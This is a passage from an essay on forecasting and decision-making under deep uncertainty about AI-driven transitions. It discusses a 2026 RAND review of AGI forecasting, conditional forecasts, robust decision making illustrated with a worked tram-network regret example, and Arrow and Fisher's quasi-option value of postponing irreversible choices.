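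Frequent forecasting also helps people discover their usual errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and general forecasters with outstanding records predicted scores on AI benchmarks. Both groups guessed too low, and the true scores fell far out in the tails of their predicted distributions. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the general forecasters were still guessing too low.

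Revising a forecast works only if observations arrive faster than the world changes, as they did for the Japanese export forecasts. If a transition is over before people notice it and agree on what they are seeing, they cannot make a second forecast. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to follow many indicators almost continuously, much as financial traders do, instead of reporting on them once a year.

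A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens first. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers would use forecasts more if forecasters wrote them this way. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of mass unemployment. A government can't tell from that figure whether retraining workers would help. Separate forecasts of 10 percent with retraining and 30 percent without it would be much more useful, and they would also average 20 percent if the two policies were equally likely.

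The difference between the two figures may still not be the effect of retraining. A government may be more likely to pay for retraining when it already expects trouble, so unemployment could be higher in the futures with retraining even if retraining reduces it. To guide a choice, the forecaster has to estimate what would happen with and without retraining in otherwise similar circumstances. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because if the government chooses retraining, nobody will learn whether the 30 percent was right.

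Even so, conditional forecasts suit a transition because they can describe the world after the change without predicting whether or when it will come. Restrepo, for example, could derive a limit on labour's share of output by assuming that computers can do all valuable work.

Publishing a forecast can make it less or more likely to come true. Marx's readers could act to prevent what he had predicted, while Moore's law helped to produce the progress it described. Gordon Moore had noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals, and the chip industry came to use the trend as a plan. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The trend was steady partly because of an agreement about how fast to work, so a forecaster who relied on it was also relying on that agreement to last.

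### What the review of 2026 finds missing

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI system first has an ability, when companies put it into wide use, and when society measurably changes as a result. Most existing methods forecast only the first. The gaps can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gaps may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than electric motors and very capable AI might help with its own adoption.

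Survey answers differ widely depending on the stage being forecast. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may be a real delay between machines being able to do the work and being used to do it, but Sarma and colleagues attribute at least part of it to how the survey framed the questions.

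The review finds no model with tested parameters that predicts AI's effects on society from its capabilities. Even how much AI's ability to write code helps people produce software is uncertain. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but programmers may still misjudge how much they help.

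Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust various signals are. They give high ratings to trends in computing power and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, and low ratings to particular dates and forecasts of economic impact. So they rate signals about the approach to a transition highest, and give one of their lowest ratings to forecasts of what comes after it. They add that nobody can have a track record on AGI, because it hasn't happened, that independent researchers have seldom tried to reproduce the most influential models, and that some benchmarks are no longer useful.

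The review isn't a systematic search of the literature, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised. It is therefore more useful as a guide to the arguments than as evidence. Four of its five research priorities would mainly improve forecasts of what AI will be able to do and when. The fifth, a model of how AI spreads through the economy, would start from data on how often firms use AI and how much each worker produces. But output per worker might be uninformative after a large enough transition.

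### Plans that survive many futures

The usual way to use a forecast is to estimate the probability of each future and choose the plan with the best average result. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper (not to be confused with Karl) and Steven Bankes proposed starting from the plan instead. Their method, robust decision making, looks for plans that do reasonably well over a wide range of futures, including ones whose probabilities nobody can agree on. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), another RAND publication, they set it out roughly as follows:

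1. Write down the available plans, the uncertain quantities, the relations between them and the measure of success.
2. Use a computer to try every plan in a large number of futures, often thousands, without yet giving the futures probabilities.
3. Calculate each plan's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. Pick a plan whose regret is usually small, and find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
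5. Alter the plan to guard against those futures, for example by adding a rule for changing course, and test it again.
6. Ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before a different plan was better.

In symbols, if plan $a$ is worth $V(a,s)$ in future $s$, its regret is

$$R(a,s) = \max_{b} V(b,s) - V(a,s)$$

where the maximum is over all the plans available, including $a$ itself. Suppose that a city council in 1890 can borrow heavily to build a large tram network (plan A) or build a small one from its savings (plan B). It considers three futures:

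| Future | A pays | B pays | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city grows along its tram lines | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| The city gets denser | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| The city loses its trade | −20 | 4 | 24 | 0 |

If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the expected values are

$$A: 5 + 3.2 - 2 = 6.2 \qquad B: 3 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 5.8$$

and the council should build the large network. Now raise the third probability to 0.12 and take the difference from the first, which falls to 0.48:

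$$A: 4.8 + 3.2 - 2.4 = 5.6 \qquad B: 2.88 + 2.4 + 0.48 = 5.76$$

The small network is now better. If the second probability stays at 0.40, the plans have equal expected value when the third is about 0.114. Hardly anybody could justify putting the probability of a city's decline over thirty years at 10 percent rather than 12 percent, so the council's choice would depend on a guess, even though the expected values are precise.

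Robust decision making narrows this to whether the probability of decline is above or below about 11 percent. If the council still can't say, it can compare the worst regrets, which are 24 for the large network and 4 for the small one, and so favour the small network. Better still, it might look for a third plan, such as building the large network in stages and stopping if trade falls off. Lempert, Popper and Bankes reached a similar answer when they studied how the world might limit pollution during a century of growth. Fixed policies all did badly in some futures, and they found that a policy did better if governments could relax its target when it proved too expensive.

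Choosing the plan with the smallest worst regret ignores probability, so it would favour the small network even if the city's chance of losing its trade were one in a million. The ranking can also depend on a plan that nobody would choose. Suppose the council considers a third plan, C, which pays 35, 0 and −60 in the three futures. Its worst regret is 64, so the council rejects it. But including C in the comparison raises the regrets in the first future to 25 for A and 29 for B, so A now has the smallest worst regret. Lempert, Popper and Bankes avoid some of these problems by using regret to find a plan's weaknesses and leaving the final choice to people.

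### A future missing from the table

The council's table doesn't include the future that came about, the car suburb. Suppose cars empty the trams and leave the council with its debts, so that A, the large network, pays −30 and B, the small one, pays −2. A's worst regret then rises from 24 to 28, which strengthens the case for B. Suppose instead that the council had bought wide strips of land for the large network, and that the city can now use them for roads. Then A might pay 6, while B pays −20 because the council has to buy land for roads at high prices. B's regret in this future is 26, which is more than A's worst regret of 24, so the large network becomes the robust choice.

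A very small probability can also reverse the comparison of expected values. With the original odds, A leads by 0.4. If the missing future is the one with the debts, and its probability comes from the other three in proportion, a 1.4 percent chance of it is enough to put B ahead. With the revised odds, B leads by 0.16, and a 0.6 percent chance of the future with the useful land puts A ahead again. The council could give its catch-all 5 or 10 percent, but it would also need to know the value of each plan there, and it can't work that out for a future it hasn't described.

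Using a computer to generate more futures doesn't necessarily help. The forecaster of 1890 could have tried ten thousand combinations of population, income and $e$, and a plan that did well in all of them would still have been tested only against cities that relied on horses. Step 4 is more promising, because someone who asks what would make a plan fail may think of a cause that the model leaves out, though what they find still depends on the ideas they already have.

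The council could also hold some money back and keep its choices open, even without knowing which future its scenarios left out. This has drawbacks, and economists have a way to work out when the benefits outweigh them.

### The value of postponing a choice

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the irreversible development of wild land. A developer who leaves the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, postponing the irreversible choice has a value that a comparison of averages leaves out, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

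Suppose that a council could build over a large park. Building now brings a gain of 1 over the next ten years. After that, the buildings will be worth 10 more than the park with probability 0.6, or 8 less with probability 0.4, and in ten years the council will know which. Building now is worth

$$1 + (0.6 \times 10) - (0.4 \times 8) = 3.8$$

This is more than zero, so building now looks better than never building. But the council can also wait and build only if the news is good, which is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. It gives up the early gain of 1 and avoids the loss of 8. If $v$ is the later value of building and $E$ stands for the average, the gain from learning before choosing is

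$$E[\max(v,0)] - \max(E[v],0) = 6 - 2.8 = 3.2$$

Arrow and Fisher called this kind of gain a quasi-option value, because the council can put off its decision, like someone who holds an option to buy a share. The council should build at once only if the early gain is more than 3.2.

To justify postponing a decision, the council needs only to expect that it will learn something that could change its mind. It doesn't have to list every possible future, which makes the argument for postponement attractive to anyone facing a transition. A society that keeps its old skills and institutions for a while has more choices if the new arrangements work badly.

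This calculation, however, holds only if the council learns what it needs in time and can still build after waiting. If the chance of learning in time is only $\ell$, waiting is worth $6\ell + 2.8(1-\ell)$, which beats the 3.8 from building now only when $\ell$ is above 31 percent. If waiting brings a chance $c$ that someone else takes the land, waiting is worth $6(1-c)$, and the council does better to build now when $c$ is above 37 percent.

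Sarma and colleagues apply this reply to AI. A government might sensibly wait for evidence of lost jobs before it pays for a large support programme, but only if it has already passed the laws and set up the offices the programme needs, which takes years. Similarly, they think governments should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines for dangerous abilities in AI models. They concede that most of their own proposals would come too late on the shortest timelines.

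Early action can close options as well. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules may protect the largest companies and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. They add that one could justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They therefore suggest starting with preparations that would be useful in most futures, such as training people to test AI systems.

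Keeping options open also helps only if someone uses them. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should lead governments to reconsider, such as an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI doing more than half of AI research. But they note that AI systems have already passed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore advise against making any response automatic. People must then decide how to respond, and they may lose the time they have to act by disagreeing about what an observation means.

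Waiting also can't provide information that comes only from going through the change. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the council learns about the land whether or not it builds. But if Paul is right about transformative experience, people can learn some of what they want to know about life after a transition only by living through it. A country can wait for another to go first, but by the time it has learned enough to decide, the first country may be powerful enough to impose a choice on it.
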